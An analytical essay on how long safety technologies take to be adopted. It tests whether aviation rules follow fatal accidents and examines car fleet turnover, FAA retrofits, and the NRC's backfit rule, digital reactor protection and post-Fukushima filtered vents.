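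The timing of American adoption fits this explanation fairly well. Plants bought Eagle-21 around the time of the 1993 policy, and large conversions then stopped until Oconee. The NRC also notes that plants made targeted digital upgrades under the existing rules while much of their safety equipment stayed analogue. However, owners would probably have modernised protection systems last even without a review, because these systems rarely have to act. Ordinary controls affect output every day, so better ones can quickly pay for themselves by preventing unplanned shutdowns.

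Weak financial returns could explain much of the delay on their own. A 2020 business case from Idaho National Laboratory, listed in the laboratory's *Safety-Related Pilot Upgrade*, described unprecedented financial pressure from cheap gas and subsidised renewables. At Diablo Canyon, for example, PG&E had permission but no longer had enough years of operation ahead to justify the expense.

Limerick's project costs $167 million. The plant's two reactors have a combined capacity of 2,317 megawatts and licences to 2044 and 2049. If they run 90 percent of the time for an average of 19 years after conversion, the project will cost about 50 cents per megawatt-hour before interest, which is small compared with wholesale prices of perhaps $30 to $50. The same project at a plant with half as many years left would cost twice as much per megawatt-hour. Idaho National Laboratory reports that another owner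 approved upgrades to 22 subsystems after a favourable business case, so the economics are not always poor. Because that project included ordinary controls as well as safety systems, it is weaker evidence about safety systems alone.

Owners had little safety reason to replace analogue shutdown systems, which were already reliable. Reliability analysts working for the NRC estimated in 1999 that the shutdown system in reactors of Limerick's type fails about six times in a million demands, and that the system in Westinghouse reactors fails about 20 times in a million with either analogue equipment or Eagle-21. The case for keeping analogue equipment weakens as it ages, because manufacturers stop making parts and technicians who know the equipment retire, although suppliers of replacements have an interest in stressing these problems.

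Regulatory approval probably explains a substantial part of the delay since 1993, but less than half of the 43 years between Paluel and Limerick's planned conversion. At Limerick, the review took 39 of the roughly 77 months from the scoping report to the planned installation, and Constellation was testing equipment during part of the review. The next few years will provide a better test. If several owners apply soon after Limerick's approval, uncertainty was holding them back, but if few apply despite rising demand for electricity, that would point to weak returns.

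### Safety innovation or hazard

The delay reduced safety only if digital protection is safer, and the NRC did not assume that it is. *Digital Computer Protection System*, the NRC's record of an old generic issue, treats digital equipment as an alternative technology that was not meant to change the safety of existing plants. Digital systems do find their own broken parts faster and can give operators clearer information, but nobody has shown a reduction in accidents comparable to the fall in crashes with stability control.

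The risk depends mainly on the backup. Suppose software disables all channels once in 10,000 demands, the target that British engineers used for Sizewell B's computers. Adding that to the analysts' six failures in a million makes the shutdown system about 18 times as likely to fail. With an independent backup that fails once in 100 attempts, the software adds only one failure in a million. The NRC was therefore right to question whether Limerick's backup was truly separate. At least at that failure rate, the policy's diversity requirement prevented a real hazard.

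Experience abroad cannot yet show whether the assumed failure rate is too pessimistic. France's digital reactors have run for roughly 850 reactor-years. With about one automatic shutdown per reactor each year, even a perfect record would show only that the system fails less than about once in every 280 times it is needed. The industry would need much stronger evidence before it could drop the backup on statistical grounds.

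Evidence about the risk of keeping analogue systems would be easier to collect than evidence about software risk. If failures of ageing analogue channels are rising, or if poor displays are causing operator errors, each year of delay adds a safety risk that regulators should weigh against the software risk. If those rates are flat, the delay has mostly cost money, and digital protection does not belong in the same reference class as airbags.

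## Testing whether adoption needed an accident

Few American utilities have bought digital protection systems, and no accident has pushed them to. Three Mile Island and Fukushima each led to new requirements within a year or so. Contrasts like this support the claim that regulators and firms adopt safety measures only after people have died, which critics of regulators call the tombstone pattern. If the claim is true, the lag between research and adoption depends mostly on when a disaster happens, and the history of the research explains little of it.

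Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency*, an entry on a website about the origins of phrases, traces the expression to 1977, when James King, a member of the NTSB, asked in a newspaper interview whether his board really had to be a tombstone agency. That was a little unfair, because the board's main job is to investigate accidents after they happen. Mary Schiavo, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, made the phrase famous in June 1996, a month after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. She told Congress that the FAA had the nickname "because they wait for a major loss of life before making a safety change". Journalists have since used it for the food and drug regulator. JurisPro's *Tombstone Methodology and the Normalization of Deviance*, an article in a directory of expert witnesses, applies the idea to the January 2025 collision near Washington.

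Several safety measures were adopted without deaths, which disproves the strict claim that adoption needs a fatal accident. Stability control spread after a Swedish car test in which nobody died, and the NRC wrote its blackout rule before any blackout had melted a core. The weaker claim, that an accident brings adoption forward by years, is more plausible but harder to test, because nobody can know when adoption would have happened without the accident.

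### An early test of the nickname

Lutte and Bowen (2000), in *The FAA*, examined the six accidents on scheduled flights by US airlines between 1988 and 1999 that killed 100 or more people. They counted the FAA's inspections, fines, certificate suspensions, warning letters and new regulations in the 12 months before and after each accident. They weighted each count by how much aviation professionals thought the activity improved safety, then averaged the results.

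| Accident | Place | Change in FAA activity |
|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | Scotland | −11.5% |
| United 232, 1989 | Iowa | +29.6% |
| USAir 427, 1994 | Pennsylvania | +4.9% |
| American 965, 1995 | Colombia | −9.9% |
| ValuJet 592, 1996 | Florida | +267.6% |
| TWA 800, 1996 | Off New York | +45.2% |

FAA activity rose after all four accidents in the United States and fell after both accidents abroad, and Lutte and Bowen concluded that the agency deserved its reputation. But with only six accidents, four rises and two falls distributed at random would place both falls after the foreign accidents one time in 15.

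The bigger problem is that most of the score seems to come from inspections of the airline involved, since it started at 47 for ValuJet and 477 for United. Inspectors evidently visit an airline more often after it crashes, but that is weak evidence of how the whole industry adopts a safety device. The clearest example is the crash of American 965 near Cali. FAA activity fell in the following year, but the crash helped bring about a rule on terrain warning that now covers nearly every airliner. The rule took four years, so the 12-month window missed it.

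### Four questions

It is more informative to take one measure at a time and ask four questions about it.

1. Was the remedy ready before the accident? If airlines were already buying it, the accident can explain only why it became compulsory.
2. Was a rule already under way? If so, the accident may have done no more than bring the date forward.
3. How quickly did the rule follow? Accidents are common enough to precede many rules by coincidence. If relevant accidents happen at random about once every three years, the chance that one fell in the 16 months before any given date is 36 percent. For the preceding four and a quarter years it is 76 percent, and for the preceding 23 days it is 2 percent.
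4. Did similar accidents earlier produce nothing? If they did, deaths alone were not enough, and something else had changed by the time the rule came.

### Ground-proximity warning

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had full control of the aircraft until the impact. A ground-proximity warning system is meant to prevent this kind of crash. It measures the height above the ground directly below with a radio altimeter and sounds an alarm if that height is shrinking too fast. Don Bateman, an engineer at an American avionics supplier, had led its development in the late 1960s, and some airlines were already fitting it by the time of the crash.

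The FAA published a rule requiring the system on large airliners on 24 December, 23 days after the crash, and gave airlines about a year to comply. That is hardly enough time to write a technical rule from scratch, so officials had probably done much of the work beforehand. Earlier crashes of a similar kind had not led them to finish it. An Alaska Airlines 727 hit a mountain near Juneau in September 1971, killing 111 people, and in December 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet flew into the Everglades while its crew dealt with a faulty landing-gear light. Without the 1974 crash, the rule would probably have come a year or two later.

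A radio altimeter measures the distance to the ground directly below, so the system gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines 757 descending towards Cali, in Colombia, turned the wrong way after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon. The alarm sounded about 12 seconds before the aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 of the 163 people aboard died. By then Bateman's company had nearly finished an improved version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn up to a minute ahead.

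The FAA proposed requiring the improved version in August 1998 and issued the rule in March 2000, with a deadline of March 2005 for aircraft already flying. The rule came more than four years after Cali, so the timing is weak evidence that Cali was the cause, especially as a Korean Air 747 flew into a hill on Guam in August 1997, killing 228 people. Some airlines had decided to fit the equipment before the FAA required it. In 1983 an Avianca 747 hit hills near Madrid after its alarm sounded, killing 181 people. That crash could not have led to the same rule, because no supplier then had a digital map of the world's terrain to sell.

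### Collision avoidance

In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. According to an FAA magazine from the early 1980s, the shock made the country aware of the deficiencies of the airways system. Congress created the FAA two years after the collision.

Engineers were also working on a device that would warn pilots directly. Its central idea, published in 1956, is to measure the time left before a collision instead of the distance between the aircraft. The unit sends a radio query to the other aircraft, calculates the distance from the delay in the reply, and divides it by the closing speed. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds. The version on today's airliners, TCAS II, first alerts the pilots to the traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend.

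Many early designs worked only if both aircraft carried the device, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost nothing. In 1981 the FAA chose a design that works with the transponders most aircraft already had for air traffic control.

Two collisions in California show how much the state of the equipment mattered. On 25 September 1978 an airliner and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, and no requirement for collision-avoidance units followed for nine years. On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82. Sixteen months later, Congress required large airliners to carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system. The death toll cannot explain the difference, because the earlier accident killed more people. But in 1978 the FAA was still choosing between designs, and by 1986 prototypes had flown on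 airliners in ordinary service.

The 1987 law set a deadline of the end of 1991, which Congress later extended to the end of 1993. At Cerritos, TCAS II could have alerted the airliner's crew to the Piper but could not have told them whether to climb or descend, because the Piper's transponder did not report altitude. In 1988 the FAA therefore required altitude-reporting transponders around the busiest airports.

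### Fuel-tank inerting

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre tank had ignited, most likely because of an electrical fault. Inerting prevents such explosions by replacing much of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen, so that a spark cannot ignite the vapour.

Airliner fuel tanks had exploded before. Lightning ignited one on a Pan Am 707 over Elkton, Maryland, in December 1963, killing 81 people, and another blew up on a Philippine Airlines 737 on the ground at Manila in May 1990, killing eight. Regulators mostly responded by trying to eliminate sparks. Some military aircraft had inerting systems, but these were heavy and expensive.

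In December 1996 the NTSB asked the FAA to consider inerting. Industry advisers later studied it twice and judged it too costly both times. FAA engineers then found that cutting the oxygen to about 12 percent was enough, though military designers had aimed for 9 percent. The higher limit allowed a much smaller system, which passes air from the engines through hollow fibres that separate out the nitrogen. The engineers flew it in the early 2000s. The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005, issued it in July 2008 and gave airlines until September 2017 to refit their existing aircraft, or a year longer in some cases.

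In 1996, regulators were not working on an inerting rule, and airlines had no affordable inerting system to install. The explosion seems to have prompted both the rule and the research into a cheaper system. Before it, nobody had much reason to look for one, since regulators believed they were already dealing with the sparks.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

ADS-B In, the cockpit traffic receiver, was on sale long before the airliner and the Army helicopter collided. Private pilots often use a portable receiver with a tablet, and some airlines have bought the equipment for newer aircraft, according to Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). The FAA decided in 2010 to require only the broadcasting half of the system, and it had no rule under way to require the receiver. According to Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des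 vols d'hélicoptères*, the NTSB's chair says the board has sought a requirement for more than 20 years, which would mean it began before its 2008 recommendation.

The airliner's collision-avoidance unit worked as designed. According to the investigators' analysis in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, it alerted the crew to traffic 19 seconds before impact. The airline's manual told pilots to look for the other aircraft and not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. Cerritos had led to TCAS II, which gives its weakest protection during landing because it does not tell pilots to climb or descend close to the ground. The airliner was only about 450 feet up, too low to receive such an instruction.

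The helicopter was not broadcasting its position. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Salina Post, attributes this to security concerns, but Homendy says the Army probably set up the transponder wrongly when installing it in April 2023. A decision to broadcast that night might therefore have made no difference. The NTSB wants yearly checks of military transponders as well as a rule.

Congress has moved more slowly than it did after Cerritos. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, in July 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously that December. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports that the Pentagon, citing costs and security risks, withdrew its support a day before the House voted in February 2026. The bill received 264 votes to 133, one short of the two-thirds the fast-track procedure required. According to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance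 ROTOR Act*, opponents argued that the bill addressed only one of the NTSB's main recommendations and tied aviation to a single technology.

In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the bill gave the military until 2031 to fit collision-prevention equipment, with exceptions for fighters, bombers and drones. Victims' families objected that some of the technology the bill relied on was not ready to install, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to delay.

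The agreement in principle that followed in November covers aircraft that already carry the broadcasting equipment (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). The pilots' union wants receivers with audible alerts built into the flight deck, not portable ones. The negotiators had no bill text at that point (AviationPros, *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*). An Army investigation published in October had found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, 2026). If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

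Smaller changes at the airport came much faster. In 2023 the regional radar facility asked for fewer arrivals per hour. The FAA refused without giving a reason, and a manager told investigators that the request had not gone further up because it was "too political". After the collision the FAA cut the rate. A system for spacing arrivals by time had gone unused for at least ten years, and the project was on hold for lack of money in February 2025, but controllers began limited use of it that October. The FAA has also barred controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The cut in the arrival rate is the best evidence in this case that the accident made the FAA willing to act, because the agency had refused the same measure before it.

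### Finished and unfinished remedies

The table splits each history at the accident usually cited as the trigger. The period before that accident starts with an earlier warning, which was a similar crash in every case except ADS-B In.

| Measure and trigger | Remedy at the time | Earlier warning to trigger | Trigger to requirement | Trigger to last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning, Virginia 1974 | On sale | 3 years (Juneau, 1971) | 23 days | 1 year |
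| Collision avoidance, Cerritos 1986 | Prototypes flown on airliners | 30 years (Grand Canyon, 1956) | 16 months | 7 years |
| Terrain maps, Cali 1995 | In late development | 12 years (Madrid, 1983) | 4 years | 9 years |
| Fuel-tank inerting, Long Island 1996 | Too heavy and costly for airliners | 33 years (Elkton, 1963) | 12 years | 21 years |
| ADS-B In, Washington 2025 | On sale | 17 years (NTSB, 2008) | None after 22 months | 7 years if the Senate's date becomes law |

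The Virginia and Cerritos accidents created the political will to require a remedy that was finished or nearly so, and each requirement came within a year and a half. After TWA 800, engineers first had to develop a remedy, which took more than half of the 12 years before the rule. Cali falls in between. ADS-B In is the exception, since the receiver was ready but a dispute over which bill to pass and what to ask of the military has caused the delay.

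An accident therefore seems to shorten the rule stage, sometimes drastically, and the other stages less. After a rule was in place, airlines still had one year to fit ground-proximity warning, five for terrain maps, six for collision avoidance and nine for inerting. A forecaster who expects an accident should still ask whether a remedy will be ready by then, because finished research lets a regulator act while people are paying attention.

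An accident can reasonably change a regulator's decision even if the regulator was not negligent before it. Before a crash, the regulator has to estimate all the deaths a rule would prevent, but afterwards it can count some that the rule would have prevented. At $13 million for each prevented death, an explosion like TWA 800 costs about $3 billion. If an agency comes to expect one such accident every 50 years instead of every 100, its estimate of the benefit of preventing them doubles. The cost-benefit test can therefore produce a tombstone pattern, in which rules follow deaths, even if everyone applies it honestly.

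### Measures without disasters, and disasters without measures

No particular crash prompted the FAA's requirement that aircraft broadcast their positions. The agency proposed the rule in 2007, mainly to handle more traffic and rely less on radar, completed it in 2010 and set a compliance deadline of January 2020. It did not have the same reason to require ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and mainly helps pilots avoid each other. Many airworthiness directives also begin before anyone is hurt, when a mechanic reports a crack or a failed part. These fixes rarely make the news, so a sample of famous safety rules will include too many that followed accidents.

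The DC-10 cargo door is the strongest evidence that adoption needed a fatal accident. On 12 June 1972, a badly designed latch let a door blow off an American Airlines DC-10 at 11,750 feet over Windsor, Ontario, and the damage cut most of the controls. Washington Monthly (1979) reports that the captain steered with the throttles and landed safely. The NTSB immediately urged the FAA to require a fix on every DC-10, but the FAA left it to the manufacturer's voluntary service bulletins. On 3 March 1974, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people, and the FAA then made the fix compulsory. The defect was the same both times and engineers had known how to correct it for 21 months, so the obvious difference is the deaths.

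Fatal accidents do not always lead to new rules, though. In May 2019, two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. The NTSB recommended that tour operators in busy areas carry ADS-B equipment that alerts pilots to traffic, but no requirement followed. Of the five mid-air collisions in this section, only Cerritos has so far led to a requirement for new cockpit equipment within two years.

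### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of an obscure 19th-century war. Those who were also told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't told, even when he asked them to ignore it.

The bias affects the record of the 2025 collision. Reporters and investigators searched that airport's data after the collision and found many warnings. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 occasions in 2024 when a helicopter on the same routes came within 500 feet of an airliner. NPR (2025) found 30 reports of near-collisions at the airport since 1987. At least a third involved military aircraft, compared with 23 percent nationally, but 30 reports are too few to show that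 the airport was unusual. Judging whether someone should have singled it out in 2024 would require the same counts for other busy airports that had no collision.

Warnings given before an accident are better evidence because hindsight could not have influenced them. The 2023 request to cut arrivals and the NTSB's 2008 recommendation are both examples. They still need to be compared with other warnings, because officials receive many and most are not followed by a disaster.

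Hindsight also affects the choice of trigger. Cerritos is the usual choice for collision avoidance because the law followed 16 months later. The same law came nine years after the San Diego collision and more than 31 years after the one over the Grand Canyon. A fairer method is to list every accident of one kind over a fixed period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many led to a requirement.

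### Flight data and incident reports

The 1974 crash in Virginia also changed how the aviation industry finds hazards. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA opened a confidential reporting system that accepts accounts from any pilot or controller. Airlines later began to analyse recordings from routine flights for hazards such as steep approaches, and since 2007 a shared programme has combined these data from many airlines. A team of officials and companies uses the results to choose safety measures, which airlines adopt without a rule requiring them.

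These methods weaken the tombstone pattern because they let people find hazards from flights that landed safely. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, so an industry that learned only from disasters would have had almost nothing to learn from. Airlines still kept changing their procedures and equipment during that time.

The 2025 collision shows where the data fall short. The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025) reports 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft in 944,179 flights at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. From 2011 to 2024, an airliner's collision-avoidance unit ordered a climb or descent because of a nearby helicopter at least once a month. Yet Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks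 Before DCA Accident* reports that an FAA risk tool flagged no near-collisions among more than 800 incidents over three years. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the shared programme also gave investigators conflicting counts.

Part of the trouble was that the threshold for counting encounters was too broad. The count of 15,214 included every time a helicopter came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of an airplane. Controllers met that situation 13 times a day and routinely handled it by asking pilots to keep each other in sight, so it looked normal. Only 85 of the encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about two a month, which was few enough to investigate each one. Analysts could have used the data to identify the hazard sooner, but the FAA would still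 have had to accept fewer flights or restrict the helicopters, and in 2023 it had refused a request for fewer arrivals.

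## From rule to full use through turnover, retrofits and backfits

The FAA's cut in the arrival rate near Washington applied to every flight from the day it took effect. A rule on new products works far more slowly. Every new American car had to have stability control by September 2011, but the rule did not cover cars already on the road, and more than half of those lacked it. The Highway Loss Data Institute expects 95 percent of registered vehicles to have it in 2034. Turnover would then take 23 years, on top of the 28 years from Bosch's first ideas to the last compliance date, for a total of 51.

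### Forecasting the fleet

Americans own about 289 million cars and light trucks and scrap about 4.5 percent of them a year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million new ones in 2026. At that rate, a rule that covers every new vehicle would change about 5.5 percent of the fleet in its first year.

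The institute builds its forecasts from counts of how many vehicles of each model year are still registered in each calendar year. It matches these with its own records of which models had a feature as standard equipment, as an option or not at all. When a feature was optional, the institute uses vehicle identification numbers supplied by 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose it.

It then projects the fleet forward to 2050. The 2024 forecast assumes that new registrations will grow by 0.7 percent a year, the average of the past 30 years. For each age, the institute calculates the share of vehicles that disappear from the register over the following year. It lowers that rate slightly for each later model year, because vehicles are lasting longer. Finally it fits a curve to the past data:

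share with the feature = Φ(a + b × calendar year + c × model year)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards 100 percent. The numbers a, b and c are the values that best fit past data.

By this method, 80 percent of registered vehicles had stability control in 2023. That is an upper limit, because the institute had no data on how many buyers chose it as an option and so counted every vehicle that could have had it. Automatic braking, for example, was available on 36 percent of registered vehicles in 2023 but fitted to about 28 percent. The institute expects automatic braking to reach 95 percent in 2045. A 2025 update, summarised by the National Safety Council, puts it at 55 percent in 2029.

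The table shows the turnover stage for four features. The airbag date is a forecast reported in *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012).

| Feature | On all new vehicles | On 95% of registered vehicles | Turnover stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front airbags | September 1998 | 2016 | 18 years |
| Stability control | September 2011 | 2034 | 23 years |
| Rear cameras | May 2018 | 2040 | 22 years |
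| Automatic braking | End of 2023, by voluntary commitment | 2045 | 22 years |

The last three figures are close partly because they come from the same model. The airbag's stage was probably shorter because the fleet was younger. The average age of American cars rose from 8.9 years in 2000 to 14.5 in 2025, and that of light trucks from 8.4 to 11.9, according to government figures in SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*. A forecast that uses the airbag's 18 years for a new device will probably be too optimistic.

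The Highway Loss Data Institute's forecasts have been both too high and too low. Using 2016 data, it predicted that about 5 percent of vehicles would have automatic braking in 2021, but it later estimated 18 percent for that year. The data came from years when automatic braking was mostly an expensive option, and carmakers then put it in nearly all their vehicles to keep their 2016 promise. The institute's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) was much closer. It forecast 25 to 30 percent for 2024, and Moore (2025), an officer of the institute, assumed 32.4 percent in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, though he did not give a year.

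The forecast date for stability control to reach 95 percent of cars on the road has instead moved later. Automotive Fleet reported an early estimate of 34 years from its introduction, which implied 2029. In 2015 the Highway Loss Data Institute forecast 2032, and it now forecasts 2034. Sales probably explain part of the delay, since the 2015 forecast assumed that new registrations would grow by 2 percent a year. Adoption in new cars can speed up suddenly when carmakers change their plans, but the industry does not control how quickly the last old cars leave the road.

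### A simple turnover calculation

Published figures for annual sales, fleet size and average age are enough for a rough forecast. The simplest method divides fleet size by annual sales. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* divided 240 million vehicles by 10 million sales and got 24 years. Those sales were unusually low after the 2008 recession, and current figures give 18 years.

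Dividing this way assumes that owners always scrap the oldest car first. If they did, a device fitted to every new car would reach 95 percent of the fleet in about 17 years. If instead every car has the same chance of being scrapped each year, whatever its age, the share of the fleet without the device after t years is e^(−t/18), which falls to 5 percent after 18 × ln 20, or about 54 years.

The average age of cars on the road shows roughly where the real fleet lies between these extremes. If every car lasted exactly 18 years, the average age would be 9 years, and if cars were scrapped at random, it would be 18. The actual average is 12.9 years, according to the Auto Care Association's *New Report* (2026), which is about 43 percent of the way from 9 to 18. Going the same proportion of the way from 17 years to 54 gives an estimate of about 33 years.

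For stability control, counting 33 years from September 2011 gives 2044, ten years later than the institute's forecast. The main reason for the gap is that makers started early, with roughly half of new vehicles already equipped in model year 2008. Counting from then gives 2041. Weak sales since 2020 have also raised the average age of vehicles, and the calculation treats that increase as permanent.

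Recent data suggest an earlier date. The share of vehicles without stability control fell from 53 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023, a relative decline of about 10 percent a year. If that continues, the share will reach 5 percent in 2036. The institute's estimate of 2034 may be slightly early because it leaves out vehicles more than 40 model years old, none of which has the system. The simple calculation is therefore several years too slow, but the actual time is still well above the 17 or 18 years found by dividing the fleet by sales.

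Vehicle counts also understate how quickly a device protects people, because people drive new cars more than old ones. The share of traffic with stability control has therefore always been higher than the share of registered vehicles with it.

### What a mandate gains

In 2015 the Highway Loss Data Institute forecast the spread of safety features with and without a hypothetical rule covering all 2016 models. Without the rule, it expected front crash prevention (a warning, automatic braking or both) to be available on 95 percent of vehicles in 2045. The rule would have brought that forward by six years, the largest gain for any feature the institute examined.

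The gain is small because a mandate only changes the cars that would have been sold without the feature. Once manufacturers would have fitted it to nearly every new car anyway, a mandate affects only how many years of unequipped cars remain to be scrapped. Even with a 2016 rule, reaching 95 percent would have taken 23 years, until 2039.

Six years is a poor measure of the benefit, though. If every vehicle sold from 2016 to 2023 had come with automatic braking, about 128 million vehicles, or 44 percent of the fleet, would have had it at the end of 2023. The institute estimates that 28 percent did. A rule's effect is largest in the middle of the adoption curve, so a forecaster who looks only at the date when 95 percent of the fleet has the technology will undervalue the rule.

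Makers must meet the stricter American standard for automatic braking by 2029, or by 2031 if NHTSA adopts the delay. If turnover again takes about 22 years, cars that meet the standard will not make up 95 percent of the fleet until 2051 or 2053.

### Why airlines refit and car owners don't

The FAA can order changes to aircraft already flying, and it bases the deadline mainly on how hard the work is. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until operators had inspected them, and some were flying again within three weeks.

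Fitting new equipment takes longer. Two Boeing 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994 after their rudders probably moved the wrong way. In 2002 the FAA ordered a redesigned rudder control system and gave airlines until November 2008 to install it. In February 1998, after the ValuJet fire of 1996, the FAA gave airlines three years to fit smoke detectors and extinguishers in a type of cargo hold that had neither, because designers had expected a fire there to run out of oxygen. The NTSB had asked for this after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had turned it down as too expensive.

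Airlines take an airliner apart for heavy maintenance only every several years. If the deadline for a retrofit is far enough away to include one of these visits, they can do the work while the aircraft is already out of service. This is much of the reason the rule on fuel-tank inerting gave airlines nine years, with half of each airline's affected aircraft due within six. The FAA estimated in 2008 that the system would cost very roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per aircraft. The rule applied to about 2,700 aircraft already in service, so the estimated total was several hundred million dollars. An airline could recover $200,000 over ten years by adding 10 cents to each fare on a jet that carries 200,000 passengers a year.

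The FAA's estimates for airworthiness directives usually cover parts and labour but not the income an airline loses while its aircraft is out of service, so they are least reliable for short deadlines. With a long deadline, passengers keep flying in unmodified aircraft for longer. Without any retrofit, though, airlines would have flown the last unprotected jets for another 25 years or so, about as long as the car fleet takes to turn over.

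NHTSA cannot do the same for private cars, because its standards apply only up to the first retail sale. Federal regulators required trucking companies to put reflective tape on old trailers by June 2001, but a mechanic can apply tape in an hour or two, while engineers would have to match stability control to each model. At the factory prices NHTSA used for its rule, fitting it to the fifth of the fleet that still lacked it in 2023 would cost between $6 billion and $28 billion, depending on how many of those cars have anti-lock brakes. A workshop would charge far more than a factory, and many of the cars are worth little more than the retrofit would cost.

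### The backfit rule

Operating nuclear plants usually have to refit too, but the NRC must justify each new requirement under its backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission, which preceded the NRC, adopted the first version in 1970. That version allowed backfits that would provide substantial additional protection, but it set no cost test, and the staff seldom applied it. After Three Mile Island, utilities complained that the NRC was imposing requirements faster than plants could meet them and without ranking them by importance.

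The NRC adopted a stricter version of its backfit rule in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it could be read as letting the agency weigh costs when deciding what safety required. The Atomic Energy Act does not allow the agency to consider costs when setting the basic level of safety, known legally as adequate protection. The NRC reissued the rule in June 1988 so that it could weigh costs only for improvements beyond that level, and the court upheld it in 1989.

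Under the current test, the NRC must first show that a backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, so a small improvement does not qualify even if it costs almost nothing. The NRC must then show that the added protection justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis must cover the change in the risk of a release, workers' radiation exposure, installation, upkeep and the cost of shutting the plant down for the work.

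The NRC can skip this analysis in three situations:

- The change brings a plant into compliance with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection.
- The commission is redefining what adequate protection means.

The regulator must still document its reasons. When only adequate protection is at stake, it can consider cost in choosing how to achieve that protection, but not in deciding whether to act.

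Much therefore depends on which category the agency chooses, and no regulation sets a numerical threshold for adequate protection. The commission chose adequate protection as the category for the portable equipment it ordered after Fukushima. Utilities can contest the choice, as the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did after NRC staff used the compliance exception to demand changes there in 2015. The agency's senior manager withdrew the demand in 2016 because the staff had approved the same design earlier and had only changed their view of it.

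The rule gives utilities some assurance that they will not have to keep rebuilding plants they have paid for, and it makes the NRC rank its ideas. It also favours the status quo, because the agency has to prove that a new requirement is worth its cost, while nobody has to prove that the plant is safe enough without it.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

Five of the six Fukushima reactors had a containment design called Mark I. In 2012 the United States had 23 reactors with the same design and 8 with its successor, Mark II. These containments are small, and steam and hydrogen from a melting core can push the pressure beyond what they can withstand. Operators then have to vent the gas, usually through a pool of water that traps some of the radioactive material. A filter on the vent pipe would catch most of the rest, apart from gases such as xenon.

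Sweden had filtered vents on all its reactors by the end of 1988, and France and Germany fitted them widely afterwards. In March 2012 the NRC ordered reliable vents but did not require filters. That November its staff recommended adding filters, at about $15 million per reactor. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost. They based the recommendation on qualitative reasons, mainly the uncertainty of the risk estimates and the importance of the containment once the core has melted.

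The staff assumed about two core-damage accidents in 100,000 years of reactor operation, which gives one reactor roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident over 25 years. A $15 million filter would then break even only if it prevented about $30 billion of damage in an accident. Discounting future benefits raises that figure.

The industry argued that water mattered more than filters. In a Mark I containment, a molten core that spreads across a dry floor can melt through the steel wall, letting gas escape without passing through a filter. Pumping water onto the floor protects the wall and also traps radioactive material, so plants could get much of the benefit with equipment they were already buying. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards also preferred a performance target that each plant could meet in its own way.

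Supporters of filters, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that a filter would still work even if operators had trouble getting water to the right place. They also pointed out that some reactors abroad already had filters. A filter might make operators more willing to vent early, since less radioactive material would reach nearby towns.

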